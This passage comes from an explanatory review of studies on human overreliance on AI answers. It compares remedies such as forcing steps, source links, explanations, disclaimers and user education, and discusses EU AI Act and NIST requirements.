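Forcing reduced overreliance, but on questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, but it suggests that forcing led people to reject some right suggestions as well as more wrong ones.

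The three steps did about equally well, and people rated the interfaces with them as somewhat more complex (2.95 out of five, compared with 2.64). Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those people's rate of getting both the ingredient and the substitute right rose from 2% to 11%. The rate for everyone else rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But on the easier task of picking the ingredient, both groups improved by similar amounts.

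Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting chatbot users from manipulative design, describes a study with a sample of 373 in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy thinking hard.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then answered again after seeing advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group saw the argument or calculation without the final answer, so they had to work it out themselves. On the logic questions, people in this group rejected bad advice 63% of the time, compared with 44% for people who saw ordinary advice. They also followed good advice less often (58% compared with 66%), though that difference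 could be due to chance.

The drawback was clearer on the bean estimates. The share of people who moved towards good advice at all fell from 91% to 67%, and people spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt. Some probably decided that finishing the sum was not worth the trouble. Another group, who saw the model's less certain words in red, also rejected more bad advice on the logic questions. But they rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and the highlighting didn't measurably improve their choice of which advice to follow.

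Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the advice, which is itself a forcing step. The interventions might therefore have a larger effect on people who normally ask the chatbot first.

### Links, explanations and contradictions

A link to a source adds less friction, because the user can ignore it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared links with explanations in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and saw one reply to each from an invented model called Theta. Half of the replies gave the wrong answer, half included an explanation, and half included three links, so that every combination appeared. The researchers produced the text with ChatGPT and took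 the links from the AI search engine Perplexity.

| Share of people who agreed with Theta | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links without an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by six. The six-point rise was too small to be statistically significant by itself, but the links clearly affected the two kinds of answer differently, as a good remedy should.

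People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Some people who agreed with a wrong answer probably already believed it, so the differences between columns are more informative than any single percentage.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links and did not click. Some of that difference may be because careful people click more. It is discouraging that even the people who opened the links usually answered incorrectly in these cases, since the links were real and mostly accurate.

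Links can also influence people who don't click them. In the comments, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers with no links. If a product always supplies links, their absence can't serve as a warning, and the small rise in agreement with right answers might disappear. Worryingly, when Theta was wrong, links raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of seven. The experiment did not include invented or irrelevant links, which might also raise confidence without helping anyone find the mistake.

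Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how often the model is right. Compared with links alone, showing both lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when Theta was wrong and raised it by 6.5 when Theta was right. On those figures, adding the explanation raises overall accuracy if the model is right more than about 57% of the time, as current chatbots are on most ordinary questions. A designer might still leave it out where wrong answers are especially harmful.

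Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One first stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 70% of the time and with the other wrong explanations 83% of the time. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. That seems worth trying, since most people accepted an answer even when its own numbers disproved it. But the contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people less likely to accept right answers.

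The effort of checking an AI's answer probably matters too. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. By that reasoning, a link to the one relevant paragraph should help more than a link to a 40-page report.

### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is even easier to add. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, one group saw the same sentence, beginning "Remember to verify this information", after every piece of advice. On the logic questions, this group followed good advice 71% of the time and rejected bad advice 56% of the time, compared with 66% and 44% for people who saw no disclaimer. The disclaimer was the only intervention in the experiment that improved both figures.

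The result could easily be due to chance. The researchers made 12 comparisons across the two tasks, each between one group's ratio of good to bad advice followed and that of the ordinary-advice group, and only this one was significant, with a p-value of 0.04. The disclaimer did not measurably improve the ratio for the bean estimates, or final accuracy in either task. Each person also saw it only four times, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore it.

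In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 invented medical chats, seven of which contained a disclaimer. The disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. This is weak evidence against disclaimers, because the chats also differed in accuracy and tone, and people reported only what they thought they would do. The survey does suggest that patients need some kind of help, since 36% of participants judged advice about a headache with disturbed vision to be accurate when the researchers had labelled it inaccurate.

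Models have nearly stopped giving one kind of medical disclaimer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 health questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

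The researchers counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. They did not count "I suggest you consult your physician", although it may do more to get a patient to a doctor. They also used the developer interface, so their figures leave out any warning that a chatbot's own website displays. Their results show that explicit disclaimers have almost vanished from answers, but patients may still see other warnings.

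Sharma and colleagues report that the share of medical images for which models gave disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks wrong. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image, which would put the average for the four 2025 models at about 10%.

The older disclaimers were also badly placed. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can lead to poisoning. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. They did not test how patients respond, but adapting the disclaimer to the danger seems the better part of their proposal.

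### Teaching people how models work

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which people who understood more about a language model were worse at judging it. In the study, 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools were asked to write a job application letter with an assistant based on GPT-3.5. Half watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers then made the assistant put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

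People who had seen the longer video understood the assistant better, but they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. The researchers rated the two groups' letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone. They suggest that understanding the system may have led people to trust it too much.

The result has other possible explanations. Only 42% of the longer-video group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this affected which suggestions people accepted, but with 24 people in each group they could easily have missed an effect. Nine minutes of video may also have tired people. In a pilot with eight people, the result was reversed: 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who learned how the assistant worked contained mistakes, compared with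 22% for the others. Knowing how a model picks its next word does not help anyone notice a misspelling, and the study is a good reason to doubt that explaining the mechanism is enough. It is poor evidence, though, that explaining it causes harm.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found across seven studies that people who know less about AI are generally more willing to use it. For example, university students who knew less were more willing to use it for their assignments. The researchers attribute this to a sense of magic and awe when AI does something that seems to need human qualities. The pattern reversed for tasks that do not seem to need those qualities.

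The less knowledgeable people were more willing to use AI but rated it as less capable than the better informed did, so their willingness isn't evidence that ignorance causes overestimation. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary of the research, suggests that promoting AI as "magic" may lead consumers to overestimate it. That could happen, but these studies don't establish it. The studies do suggest that teaching people about AI might make them less eager to use it while raising their opinion of what it can do.

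Experience doesn't seem to replace instruction. The expert programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, more frequent chatbot users thought more highly of the advice but were no better at deciding when to follow it. Denecke and Gabarron found no clear link between trust in the medical chats and either past use of chatbots for medical advice or confidence in understanding health information.

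Teaching users a particular habit looks more promising than teaching them how a language model works. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports on a short workshop for middle-school students who used a language model for science problems. Afterwards, they were less willing than other students to accept a vague prompt, and they asked more follow-up questions when the first prompt was likely to produce a poor answer. They were only slightly better overall at telling vague prompts from precise ones, and that difference could be due to chance, so they may partly have become more cautious in general.

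In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model in training. They later reported knowing more about AI than a control group did, but trust fell by about the same amount in both groups (0.43 points and 0.37). Both groups' lessons had discussed AI's limitations, which may have lowered trust. These results don't show whether the lower trust was more accurate.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose giving the public simple summaries of how well a model does at different kinds of task, because a score of 85% on a technical test means little to most people. These summaries would directly correct users' overestimates of what the model can do. Ibrahim and colleagues also expect education to achieve less if products encourage overreliance.

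### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Suppose a supermarket chain buys a language-model system from a software firm to rank job applicants. Under the Act, the firm is the provider, the supermarket is the deployer, and hiring is a high-risk use. Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that cover the system's accuracy, abilities and limits. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The recruiter in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, and remain aware of automation bias.

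The Act lets companies decide how to keep a recruiter aware, but awareness may not be enough. Everyone in the letter-writing experiment noticed that the assistant made mistakes, and some apparently kept faulty suggestions anyway. A better test, which Article 14 does not require, would be to plant bad rankings among the good ones and count how many bad ones recruiters catch and how many good ones they reject. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that regulators can't enforce rules on overreliance effectively without precise measures of when it occurs.

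Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Even after those dates, neither article will normally cover a general chatbot that somebody asks about painkillers, because its provider doesn't offer it for a high-risk purpose.

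Article 4, on AI literacy, covers systems at every level of risk and has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate AI for them, know enough about it. The Digital Omnibus amended this article too. The European Commission had proposed replacing the companies' duty with one for itself and national governments to encourage such training. Both the original duty and that proposal concern people who work with AI for an organisation, not its customers. Teaching staff how language models work also might not help them catch more mistakes.

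In the United States, NIST's guidance on generative AI suggests that organisations developing or using these systems keep a record of human-like features in an interface, avoid judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests, involve users in testing, and monitor the results when people and AI work together. Monitoring these results comes closest to measuring overreliance. All of these actions are voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission may still take action against a company that exaggerates what its product can do.

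### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Cost to the user | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, clicking or answering first | Lower in one experiment, no change in another | Probably slightly higher | Up to 30 seconds per answer, more complex interface | Moderate, but mostly not from language models |
| Leaving out the final answer | Lower | Higher for estimates, unclear for logic questions | Much more time | Moderate (one randomised experiment) |
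| Highlighting uncertain words | Lower for logic questions | Possibly higher | More time, advice seems less useful | Weak |
| Adding explanations | Higher | Lower | Some reading | Fairly strong |
| Adding links to accurate sources | Lower | No increase, possibly lower | About 10 to 30 seconds per answer | Moderate (one randomised experiment) |
| Visible contradictions | Lower | Unknown | Little | Weak (three questions, not randomised) |
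| The same disclaimer on every answer | Possibly lower | No clear change | Very little | Weak |
| Teaching how a model works | Possibly higher | Unknown | A few minutes | Weak (48 people) |
| Teaching a specific habit | Possibly lower | Unknown | A short workshop | Weak |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the design | None, because the duties do not apply yet |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Staff time for training | No direct test |
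| NIST's suggested actions | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the action | No direct test |
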